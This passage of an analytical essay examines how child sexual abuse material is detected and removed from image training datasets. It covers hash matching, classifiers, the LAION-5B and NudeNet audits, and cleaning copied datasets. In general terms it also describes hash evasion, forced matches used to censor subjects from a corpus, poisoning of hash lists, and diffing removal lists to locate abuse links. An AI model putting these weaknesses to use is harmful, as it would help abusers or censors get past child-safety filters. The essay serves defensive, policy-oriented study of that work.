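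The hotlines could not use all of DualShield, because the pictures they list are already in circulation and it is too late to prepare them before publication. Companies have only the hashes, so a hotline would have to supply hashes of the noisy versions of each listed picture. The method would also need far more computing. If each picture required 100 comparisons on noisy copies, a scan that took a thousand laptops five days would take them more than a year. Many existing lists use PhotoDNA or PDQ, neither of which relies on a neural network.

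Human review is a simpler answer to forced matches, because a trained reviewer can clear a harmless photograph even if its hash matches closely. Young and colleagues therefore recommend manual review of possible matches, though they warn that storing what reviewers need can greatly increase costs. Microsoft also has its analysts check the images behind hashes from other organisations before it relies on those hashes. In 2024 it scanned more than 9.6 billion items on its messaging services, identified over 26,000 as abuse material and later reversed its decision on 22.

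The small number of reversals suggests that forced matches were not a common problem there. It does not measure evasion, because nobody reviews pictures that the software did not flag.

Reviewing an image also cannot establish who posted it, so someone can incriminate an innocent person without breaking a hash, by posting abuse material from that person's account. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 after finding that the people reported had done nothing wrong. Someone had hijacked their social media accounts and posted the material. The detection software had worked correctly, but a prosecutor still had to read every case.

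### When the target is a training corpus

These studies and cases concern platforms and phones, so any implications for training data are inferences. A false match in training data is much less likely to lead police to an innocent person, because a scraped picture has no uploader attached, whereas Microsoft's reports to the CyberTipline include a user's account name, the time and an IP address. At worst, a forced match might cast suspicion on the website that hosts the picture, and a reviewer could prevent that by looking at the picture before anyone reports it.

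Someone could also cause matches on purpose to get lawful pictures deleted. To keep a particular event or group of people out of a model's training data, they might alter photographs of that event or group to match a hash list. This would have little effect on a subject with millions of pictures, but could have a much larger effect on one with only a few hundred. The alterations could also be cruder than on a platform, since hardly anyone looks at individual pictures in a collection of billions.

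A developer who deletes every match without looking would probably never notice the forced matches. A few hundred of them would be hard to spot among false flags as numerous as Amazon's. Reviewing a random sample of deletions would give a fair estimate of the overall error rate but could easily miss a small group of related pictures. Sorting the deleted files by website or caption before sampling would make such a group easier to find.

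An attacker who could add entries to the list might not need to alter any pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, 2022) showed that someone who controlled a small part of a hash list could use a phone-scanning system to watch for pictures of chosen places. Systems that were better at recognising altered copies were also better at this surveillance. Similarly, a false entry could remove lawful pictures and their near copies from every training dataset checked against the list. The hotlines' repeated reviews make this difficult, but lists that accept hashes from the public have less protection.

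Developers have one advantage over platforms because they scan in private. A user can often tell whether a platform has blocked an upload, but someone who posts an altered picture on a website may never learn whether a crawler collected it or a scanner removed it. A developer can also make the attacker's task harder by adding a second hash function and keeping it secret. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) suggest this measure against forced matches.

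The developer would then have to decide how to combine the two hash functions. Deleting a picture only when both match would stop most forced matches, but an evader would need to defeat only one of them. If a match from either function were enough, the developer would catch more altered copies but also wrongly delete more pictures. For a training corpus, deleting on either match is usually better because a wrong deletion does little harm.

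Evasion could also affect a corpus without anyone intending it. If an offender alters an image to get it past a platform's scanner and posts it on the open web, a crawler may collect the altered copy, and a developer using the same hash function will probably miss it too. On a platform, a user may still report the picture, and once a hotline has confirmed it and added its hash to the list, the platform can block the next upload. But the developer would have to scan the whole corpus again to find it, and anyone who had already downloaded the corpus would still have the picture.

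## Material that is on no list

Hash matching finds only copies of pictures that a hotline has already confirmed, even if nobody can fool the hash function. The first premise, that the material is listed, therefore fails for part of almost any large corpus. How much this matters depends on how much of the material is unlisted and whether other tools can find it.

### How long a picture stays unlisted

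Before a developer can match a new abuse image, someone has to find and report it, a hotline has to list it, and the developer has to fetch the updated list and scan again. The hotline's review may take days, but discovery can take years if offenders trade the image privately. There appears to be no published measurement of the whole delay, which would be hard to measure because a hotline knows when it received a file but often not when someone made it.

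Lists probably cover old material better than new, since hotlines have had many chances to find a picture that has circulated on the open web for a decade. A corpus built from a recent crawl will contain both. If the developer keeps the files, a later scan with a longer list can remove some of what the first scan missed, but the developer may already have trained a model on it.

### Why generated images are harder to list

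Takedown works well when offenders share copies of the same pictures, but someone with an image generator can make new ones instead. The generator starts from different random noise each time, so even the same request produces a new picture with a new hash. ROOST, a non-profit that provides free safety software, writes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), "Newly created material, by definition, won't match any existing hash."

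According to Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026), offenders manipulate innocent pictures of real children as well as creating entirely synthetic ones. A perceptual hash might still match a lightly altered copy of a listed abuse image, but it can't match an image made from a lawful family photo, because the original was never on a list.

Hotlines can add a generated image to a list once they have found it. NCMEC offers companies a list of AI-generated CSAM, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*. Companies can use such a list to detect circulating copies of those images, but not new images that a model generates.

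### What the IWF's counts measure

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 40% more in half the time, or about 2.8 times as many per month. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), citing The Guardian, adds that the count includes only images that met the legal definition of abuse material. It excludes videos, which the IWF says have increased noticeably.

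These figures count what one British hotline found and assessed. They could rise because offenders made more images, people reported more of them, or analysts searched harder. ROOST cautions that hotline figures reflect rates of detection and reporting, not the true volume of abuse. The count would also omit any generated image that an analyst mistook for a photograph.

More importantly for hash matching, an analyst has seen every image in the count, so the IWF can add its hash to the list. The count measures the generated material that hotlines have already found. It does not show how much they have yet to find, or how much of that undiscovered material a web crawl would collect.

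Other published totals use different units. TechBriefly's *OpenAI releases child safety blueprint to fight AI enabled abuse* (2026) attributes to the IWF a figure of over 8,000 "instances" in the first half of 2025. Since that exceeds the 4,512 images for the whole year, the two figures must count different things and cannot be combined to show a trend.

Safer by Thorn describes AI-generated material as a small share of all CSAM, and the 4,512 generated images of 2025 equal about 1.4% of the 317,101 files the IWF newly identified that year. Most of the unlisted material in a corpus collected today is therefore probably photographs and videos that were made without AI and that no hotline has seen. A hash list would have this gap even without image generators, but generators could widen it quickly.

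Children can sometimes shorten the delay, because the child in a picture may be the first person outside the group sharing it who can recognise it as a fake. According to InternetUA, children had already made 420 reports in 2026 through the IWF's Report Remove service about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

### Classifiers

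A classifier is software, usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures. A developer trains a CSAM classifier on confirmed abuse images and other pictures. The classifier then estimates how likely a new picture is to show abuse, and flags it if the estimate is above a threshold the operator chooses.

A classifier scores a picture by what it shows, so it can flag a photograph taken yesterday but cannot identify a known file. A hash match points to a specific list entry that an analyst has already confirmed. A classifier's flag is only an estimate, and a person then has to make the first decision about the picture.

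PhotoDNA tends to wrongly match pictures with similar layouts, whereas a classifier is more likely to wrongly flag lawful pictures whose subject matter resembles that of abuse material, such as family photographs of children at the beach or pornography with young-looking adults.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for novel material. Thorn's and Google's made up the overwhelming majority of the outside tools that platforms disclosed using. None of the classifiers' makers had published a model card, which describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it fails.

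### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in still images, free to organisations it approves. The company describes it as the first widely available CSAM classifier with a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for it, the first for any CSAM classifier.

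A company cannot lawfully collect its own abuse images for training, so OpenAI worked with NCMEC, which allowed it to train and test the classifier on access-controlled material from past cases. The model card describes how OpenAI handled this data, which definitions it used and how it dealt with duplicates. If copies of one picture were in both the training set and the test set, the classifier could score well by recognising that picture, and the test would overstate its ability to find new material.

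OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the number of correct flags stays the same and total flags fall to 52% of the old number, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.92, whatever the old tool's precision was. The new precision still depends on the old one, so the table shows three invented cases in which the old tool flags 1,000 images and the new one flags 520.

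| Abusive images found by both | Old precision | New precision | Wrong flags, old tool | Wrong flags, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.9% | 990 | 510 |
| 100 | 10% | 19% | 900 | 420 |
| 400 | 40% | 77% | 600 | 120 |

The new tool flagged 520 images, so if both tools found the same number of abusive images, that number was at most 520, and at least 48% of the old tool's flags were wrong. The comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools missed.

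Three companies that tested the classifier early reported results, which Newsroom America summarised:

- At fal, which runs image and video generators for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as novel CSAM.
- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

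These percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked or averaged. The figure from fal is a precision that covers only the classifier's highest-confidence flags. A ban at invideo AI reflects the company's rules as well as what the picture showed. SafetyKit measured the share of one type of material that the classifier caught, but did not measure false flags.

In the model card, ROOST also reports that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST warns that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic.

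### What outside researchers made of it

In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the card because it gives safety teams the information they need to set thresholds and decide when to bring in human reviewers. The assessment is not fully independent, because one co-author, Camille François, is from ROOST, which had connected the classifier to its own software for the launch.

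The researchers did, however, draw attention to a large racial gap in the card's results. The main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other groups reported. If the test set resembles real material, the classifier misses nearly four in ten images of Black children, about two and a half times the rate for the next worst group. The researchers want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

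They also point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because no other company publishes such results. A classifier trained on different material, such as the British police's image database, might have quite different weaknesses. The card calls for shared, independent tests of all such tools, and ROOST has started researching their accuracy.

### From user uploads to a web crawl

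OpenAI's comparison used people's uploads, and two of the three partners run services where people make images or videos. Thorn already markets its classifier for screening training datasets, but good results on uploads are weak evidence of how any classifier would perform on a web crawl.

The main difference is rarity. Listed material was more than 3,000 times rarer in LAION-5B than among the files the IWF's Image Intercept checked. Nobody knows how rare unlisted material is in either place. If it is 1,000 times rarer in a crawl than at fal, and the classifier is otherwise just as accurate, every 28 false flags would come with about 0.07 correct ones instead of 72. Only about one flag in 390 would be correct.

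The innocent pictures differ too. A crawl contains many product photos and logos, which should be easy to classify, but also pornography and family pictures, which may be harder. The 48% reduction could therefore be larger or smaller on the web. If it did carry over, a developer facing 580,000 flags, the number that an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce in a corpus the size of LAION-5B, would have about 302,000 to review instead. Raising the score needed for a flag would reduce the number further, but the classifier would miss more abuse.

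### Combining the methods

Several AI companies already check user uploads with a combination of hash lists, classifiers and human review. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, Runway, which makes video generators, says it checks uploads against hash databases, runs a classifier to find unknown material and manually reviews everything flagged. It sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. OpenAI described a similar combination in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), where it also said it removes abuse material from its training data and reports what it confirms.

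A developer would run hash matching on a corpus first, because it takes little compute and its flags lead to confirmed files, and then run the classifier on what remained. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 abuse images, half of them listed. If hash matching finds 95% of the listed ones, it removes 475. A classifier that detects 85% of the rest would find another 446, leaving 79. At the 61.3% detection rate for images tagged as showing Black children, it would leave 203. Both figures assume that the developer can set the classifier as loosely as OpenAI did in its tests, but a web crawl might produce too many false flags for that.

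A developer could avoid most of the reviewing by deleting everything the classifier flags. Hash matching's wrong deletions are scattered across many subjects, but the classifier's wrong deletions would probably be concentrated among lawful pictures of children. The result would begin to resemble concept filtering, the removal of a whole subject from a corpus. Some developers might want that, but they should choose it deliberately.

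Deleting a file without review does more harm when the material is on no list. A hotline already knows about a picture that matches a hash, but the developer may be the first to find one that a classifier flags. If the developer deletes the file without looking, the picture stays on the website and no hotline learns of it. If a reviewer confirms the picture and reports it with its web address, the hotline can have it taken down and add its hash to the list.

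OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST offers free software called Coop for both tasks, which removes much of the expense for a small developer. The developer still needs trained reviewers to look at the images.

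## What audits of training datasets found

In late 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images using hash lists, a classifier and human confirmation. People had previously reported worrying captions or pictures, but nobody had measured the problem. Thiel found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

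LAION ran its own check in 2024 and removed 2,236 links. It calls that number an upper bound, but Thiel thinks the real total could be several times what he found. They disagree mostly because their searches could detect different things.

### Warnings and filters before the audit

LAION built its indexes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public web pages. In *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann (2021), wrote that LAION could not guarantee the archive was free of illegal content, so it made its own filters. The first estimated whether a picture was sexually explicit, and the others removed explicit or doubtful pictures that also seemed to involve a minor. Schuhmann called the filtering very conservative because it removed many harmless pictures. But the later filters depended on the first, which missed more explicit pictures than it caught in a small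 sample that LAION checked by hand.

A few weeks later, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe reported in *Multimodal datasets* (2021) that ordinary searches of LAION-400M returned pornography and scenes of sexual violence. They gathered about 25,000 entries with suggestive words in the caption or web address and found that LAION's software had labelled only about one in 19 as explicit. Because word matching is crude, many of those entries may have been harmless, so the test does not give a reliable error rate.

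Birhane and colleagues also warned that datasets on this scale include illegal images, including images of sexual abuse. LAION had estimated that every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion entries, but Birhane's team expected careful cleaning to cost far more. The researchers found their audit distressing and worked away from their offices so that coworkers would not see the images.

LAION's engineers knew the filters might fail. In a 2021 chat quoted by 404 Media, lead engineer Richard Vencu wrote that "there's no guarantee all of them are out." LAION still avoided commercial tools such as PhotoDNA for the larger index because, as *LAION-5B* explains, it wanted everything behind the dataset to be open source.

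In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel told Justin Hendrix that LAION could have removed every known image of child sexual abuse during the crawl if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. This is an overstatement, since PhotoDNA misses some altered copies. But LAION's crawlers already had to download each picture to compare it with its caption, so hashing it then would have added little work and would also have covered pictures that later disappeared from the web.

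In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. The AI researcher Alex Champandard called the delay "highly questionable", according to 404 Media. After Champandard posted about the dataset, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, responded that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none. Their failure to find any was weak evidence that the dataset contained none, because few people had access to hash lists or could lawfully view suspected material.

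### How Thiel searched without seeing the pictures

Thiel's team began work in September 2023 after a tip from Champandard. The team sent a first sample of web addresses to PhotoDNA, and none of the pictures matched.

Most US institutions are not allowed to view CSAM even to verify it, so the researchers worked with image URLs and hashes. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service fetched the image at each URL and compared it with known CSAM. Thiel told Hendrix that he thought the service allowed five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole index would take 37 years.

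The team could not check every entry, so it began with those that LAION's own software had marked as likely to be explicit. This made the audit much less likely to find abuse images that the software had wrongly marked as harmless. The audit covered more than 32 million entries (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023), or about 0.5% of the index.

Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, examined the matches, removed errors, and noted cases in which they could not judge a person's age. Thiel needed the confirmed matches for a similarity search that suggested other entries with related content. If PhotoDNA had wrongly matched a photo of a toaster, to use Thiel's example, the search would have suggested unrelated entries. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which the team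 sent to PhotoDNA.

The team then ran Thorn's classifier on pictures that PhotoDNA had not matched and sent the images it flagged most strongly to the Canadian analysts. NCMEC also supplied exact hashes, which the researchers compared with hashes already in the dataset's metadata, a method that works even if a link is dead. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that these methods together detected "many hundreds" of known images, along with new candidates that outside parties later verified.

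The 2,218 suspected items that were not confirmed may still have been correctly flagged. The Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Some images may have gone offline before an analyst could open them, since about 30% of the addresses Thiel's team checked no longer worked.

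The images came from mainstream social media and adult video sites. Many large platforms use hash matching, but Thiel told Hendrix that they usually check a picture only when someone uploads it. A picture can therefore stay online for years if the user posted it before the platform began scanning, or before a hotline listed its hash. He suggested that platforms scan the pictures they already store.

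LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before Stanford published the audit. LAION (2023) described the withdrawal as temporary and precautionary. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because with private notice LAION could have taken the index down before news reports revealed what was in it.

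### LAION's check with 16 million hashes

In early 2023, LAION had computed exact hashes of the pictures behind its links to detect whether anyone replaced a picture after LAION indexed it. Between February and April 2024, it compared these hashes with lists from the two hotlines and from Thiel, without opening any of the links.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
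|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION counted 2,236 links in total, so some links must have matched more than one list. Thiel's list produced more than one match for every two hashes. The Canadian Centre's produced one for every 12,400, and the IWF's one for every 122,000.

Thiel's list did so well because its hashes came from the dataset itself. A hotline's exact hash will not match a copy of a picture that has been resized or recompressed. Once Thiel's team had found an altered copy with PhotoDNA, they could record its exact hash, which LAION could then use to find it. Some of Thiel's hashes may also have come from pictures that only the classifier had found, which were not on the hotlines' lists.

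The Canadian Centre combines exact and close matching, including PhotoDNA, when it searches the web, according to Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*. LAION could not do close matching with its stored exact hashes. It would have had to download the pictures again, and many were no longer available.

Together, the hotlines' lists matched at most 1,147 different links. If LAION had used only those lists, at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, or nearly half, would have stayed in the index. Some of these may lead to lawful pictures, because Thiel's list seems to have included suspected items as well as confirmed ones. The hotlines' lists also matched 522 links that were not on Thiel's list, which is unsurprising because the audit covered so little of the index.

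LAION does not explain why many of Thiel's 3,114 hashes matched nothing. Some websites may have changed their files between early 2023, when LAION computed its hashes, and the audit that autumn. LAION may also have lacked hashes for some of the pictures.

LAION concluded that automated filters are not reliable enough on their own, and it advised other dataset builders to get hash lists from hotlines. Its results support that advice, but they also show that a developer should ask for perceptual hashes and use them while it still has the images.

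### How much was there

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM known to its partner hotlines in July 2024. It argues that many of the matching links must be dead because hotlines try to get known material taken down. It subtracts the 1,008 links that Thiel reported as live and confirmed, and concludes that the other 1,228 are very likely dead. LAION also says its result refutes claims that the dataset contained "many thousands" of such links.

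The subtraction is not valid because Thiel examined only part of the index. A link could be missing from his 1,008 because it was dead, because nobody could confirm the picture, or because he never checked it. LAION did not open the links, so it does not know how many still work.

LAION's upper bound of 2,236 may be a reasonable limit on working links to exact copies of pictures on the lists, but it does not limit the number of altered copies or of abuse images that no hotline had seen. LAION is sometimes careful about this, but elsewhere it calls 2,236 an upper bound for suspected CSAM in the original LAION-5B. Thiel had already found 3,226 suspected items, so that broader claim could be true only if about a third of them were innocent or duplicates.

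Thiel's audit report, as quoted by 404 Media, calls his number "inherently a significant undercount" because hash lists are incomplete, images disappear from the web, the researchers had no original set of images, and software that flags unsafe images makes mistakes.

If 30% of the links were dead and the images behind them were as likely to show abuse as the rest, the dead links alone would make the full number about 1.4 times what a search of live links could find. Thiel gave Hendrix a similar range, 30% to 50% more, and added that abuse images probably disappear faster than other images. His "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found.

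He did not say which of his two counts he meant to multiply. Multiplying the 1,008 confirmed items by two to five gives about 2,000 to 5,000, a range that includes LAION's 2,236. Multiplying the 3,226 suspected items instead gives about 6,500 to 16,000, far above LAION's number.

The overlap between the lists allows another rough estimate. The hotlines' lists matched just over a third of the links that Thiel's list matched. If they matched the same share of all the abuse images in the index, their roughly 1,140 matches imply a total of about 3,150. This could be too low, because all the lists are more likely to include pictures that have circulated widely, or too high if many of Thiel's suspected items were lawful. It also excludes pictures for which LAION had no hash. A total of a few thousand fits the evidence better than LAION's upper bound, but no one has searched thoroughly enough to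 rule out a much larger number.

LAION treats dead links as a reason to think 2,236 is too high. That makes sense for estimating how many of the pictures can still be downloaded, but not for estimating how many were used to train earlier models, because a model trained in 2022 may have been trained on a picture that disappeared in 2023.

### The NudeNet audit

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection audited NudeNet, a much smaller collection that researchers use to develop software that detects nudity. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Centre reported nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities had identified or the Centre already knew of.

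The Centre's count is about one image in 1,000, a rate more than 2,000 times that of the links LAION removed. The rates are not directly comparable because the Centre counted a wider range of harmful material, but a collection of mostly sexual images is also much more likely to contain abuse than a general crawl. Unlike Thiel and LAION, the Centre could use image matching and then have its analysts review pictures, because NudeNet is a collection of pictures, not links, and the analysts may lawfully view abuse images.

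Even so, 680 is not a full count, because the Centre did not search for abuse images it had not seen before.

The NudeNet dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. The site stopped offering the identified images after the Canadian Centre for Child Protection sent a removal notice. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited NudeNet, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The Centre reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier or model. Researchers who used only the classifier may never have had the images, so the number of citations does not show how many copies exist.

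Nobody seems to have checked the collection properly in those six years, although many of its users worked on detecting harmful content. The Centre wants university ethics boards to ask where a project's training data comes from and whether anyone has taken reasonable steps to keep abuse material out. It also wants distributors to give users a way to report illegal images. These measures would cost little. A hotline could also check a collection of this size far more easily than one of several billion images.

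### Only open datasets face outside audits

Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. He expected people to treat his findings as an argument against open-source AI, but he told Hendrix that other generators probably have the same problem to varying degrees. Birhane and colleagues objected to how LAION had released its data but partly agreed with LAION on the value of open datasets. They welcomed the chance to examine a type of dataset that large companies usually keep private.

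The audits therefore cannot show whether open datasets contain more abuse material than closed ones. The little evidence about closed datasets comes from the companies that own them. For example, Amazon's 4,376 confirmed items from 2025 are more than four times Thiel's confirmed count, but the number of files they came from is unknown.

Because its datasets were public, LAION had to withdraw them and answer for them in the press, which a company that had collected the same pictures in private would not have had to do. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, which makes it hard to tell how far current image generators rely on LAION.

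Published accounts conflict even about which older models were trained on LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Google's Imagen among the models trained on parts of it. But Google told 404 Media that Imagen had never used LAION-5B, and that only an unreleased early research version had been trained on LAION-400M. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, said that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B, but did not say whether that part contained any of the images Thiel found. The evidence does not establish the claim in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) that any model trained on the dataset had learned from abusive material.

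Many open datasets have had no comparable check. Stanford scanned only LAION's data, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, so other public collections may also contain abuse images. DataComp CommonPool, a later index, is an obvious candidate because it also draws on Common Crawl and, according to its creators, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, which reports the creators' statement, examined the index for personal data but not for abuse material.

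Other audits addressed different problems. *Large image datasets* (2020) raised privacy concerns about pictures of children in ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined how automatic filtering changes which groups of people appear in DataComp. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* studied the software LAION used to select attractive pictures. Developers cannot use any of this work to determine whether a dataset is free of known CSAM.

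Few people can do that work. Thiel needed PhotoDNA, hashes from NCMEC, and help from analysts in Canada. Two researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status and work in a secure police facility, according to 404 Media. A research group without such arrangements could study the captions in a public dataset but not safely confirm what the pictures show.

Thiel wants outsiders to be able to audit closed datasets too. Developers would not have to publish their data, because a hotline or another authorised auditor could run the comparison on the developer's own computers. Such an audit could be more thorough than Thiel's if the developer has kept the pictures it downloaded, because the auditor could compute perceptual hashes for all of them, including those that have since disappeared from the web.

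## Cleaning a dataset that has already been copied

A platform removes a banned picture by deleting the file from its own servers. LAION could not do that for LAION-5B because it had discarded the pictures after indexing them, according to LAION's *Questions, answered*. The third premise requires someone to remove a matched item from every copy, but the copies belonged to people who had used the links to download the pictures, and LAION often did not know who they were. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted when it published Thiel's audit that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop people from sharing it, when no central authority hosts the data.

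### Where the copies are

Suppose that in 2022 a laboratory downloaded LAION-5B and the pictures it links to. In late 2023, Thiel's team reported one of the links to a hotline, which asked the website to delete the picture. The website deleted it, and LAION removed the link from its index in 2024, but the laboratory still has its copy.

| What someone deletes | What this prevents | What remains |
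|---|---|---|
| The picture on its original website | New downloads from that address | The index entry and every copy already downloaded |
| The entry in the publisher's index | New users of the index finding the address | The picture on the website, older copies of the index and every picture already downloaded |
| One laboratory's copy | That laboratory training on the picture again | Every other laboratory's copy |

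Deleting the original picture can make the remaining copies harder to check. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that 21.4% of the links in a small version of CommonPool failed in April 2025, although all of them had worked when its creators built the dataset in March 2023. Someone who downloaded that version in 2023 could have about 2.7 million pictures that an auditor using the links in 2025 could not see. Some of the missing pictures were still online. Nearly a fifth of the failed links returned permission errors, and some of those opened when the researchers tried them by hand, so the websites were probably blocking the download software.

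Nobody knows how many copies exist. Hugging Face counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its sister datasets, half a million of them in October 2024, but the downloaded files were tables of links to pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, came closer to counting copies of the pictures by monitoring requests to a few web addresses in each of ten datasets. They counted a download only if one visitor requested nearly all the monitored addresses for a dataset. By this test, people downloaded the English part of LAION-5B at least seven times a month.

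The largest datasets had fewer full downloads than some much smaller ones because people mostly used them as a source of subsets. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of pictures from the English part of LAION-5B. A subset includes any abuse images among the pictures its makers select, and deleting a link from the parent index does not delete it from the subset. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, LAION-5B contains an estimated 700 million duplicate images, so a picture may remain in the dataset at another address after the publisher removes one link to it.

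The risk that a small subset of a dataset contains abuse material is easy to exaggerate. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) warns that the model PLIP may have learned from such material, because its developers used 32,000 images from LAION-5B without rigorously filtering them. If those images had been chosen at random, the chance that any came from the 2,236 links LAION later removed would have been about one in 80. The chance would be much higher for a subset of 32,000 sexual images.

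Withdrawn datasets have often stayed in use. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of three image collections, DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images, which researchers used hundreds of times in published papers in the months after their creators retracted them. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) calls such collections "zombie datasets" and describes six that people kept using, partly because their creators had not clearly announced the withdrawal. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends a prominent notice on the dataset's former download page. That would warn new users, but people who already have a copy may never see it.

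These earlier datasets are an imperfect guide to LAION-5B. Their creators withdrew them over problems such as privacy violations and offensive labels, and a researcher who ignored the withdrawal risked little more than criticism. Knowingly keeping abuse images can lead to prosecution, so people with copies of LAION-5B have a much stronger reason to act. But there appears to be no count of how many have acted, and LAION says it cannot do anything about old releases shared by torrent, which transfers files directly between users' computers.

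### The removal list as a directory

Publishers normally fix a dataset by deleting the bad entries and releasing a new version. This is dangerous when the entries are links to abuse images, because anyone with a copy of the old version can compare the two and find the deleted links. Hotlines can share hashes because a hash, unlike a link, does not lead anyone to the picture.

Thiel told Hendrix that publishers keep these datasets in repositories that record every change. If LAION had deleted a few thousand links in the usual way, the public change log would have listed exactly those links. Erasing the log would not have solved the problem, because people already had the old version. 404 Media warned that anyone could compare the old version with a cleaned one and get a "roadmap" to the abuse images.

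Thiel began his audit hoping to find the images and remove them from the dataset. By the end, he thought removing individual links was not enough. He told 404 Media that websites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download, though there might be an argument for keeping some copies for research. He told Hendrix that if people kept using such datasets, their makers would have to change them much more drastically, for example by removing all explicit material or all pictures of children.

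### Hiding a few links among millions

LAION took the less drastic step of removing tens of millions of other entries along with the 2,236 suspect links when it released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The less heavily filtered version, Re-LAION-5B-research, leaves out about 65 million entries, or 1.1% of the original, which is roughly 29,000 other entries for every suspect one. Re-LAION-5B-research-safe leaves out about 176 million, including most of the sexually explicit material.

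A laboratory that still has the old dataset can compare its index with the new dataset's and delete the entries missing from the new one, along with any pictures it downloaded from them. It doesn't need a hash list, and nobody has to open a link or learn which of the deleted entries were suspect. The comparison also works for pictures that have since disappeared from the web, because it uses only the two indexes.

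The same procedure can clean a derived dataset if its makers kept the original web addresses. If they kept only resized pictures under new file names, they can't match those pictures to the new index and would need a hotline's perceptual hashes.

Losing 1.1% of a dataset this large does a developer very little harm, but the real loss may be greater. LAION gives the new dataset's size as 5.53 billion entries, about 320 million fewer than the original 5.85 billion, and does not explain why the difference is larger than either of its figures for removals. LAION also chose the removed entries with automatic filters rather than at random, so some subjects will have lost more pictures than others.

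Hiding the suspect links makes the removal list much less useful to someone looking for abuse images, but does not make it harmless. Publishing such a list is safest after hotlines have persuaded websites to delete as many of the pictures as possible.

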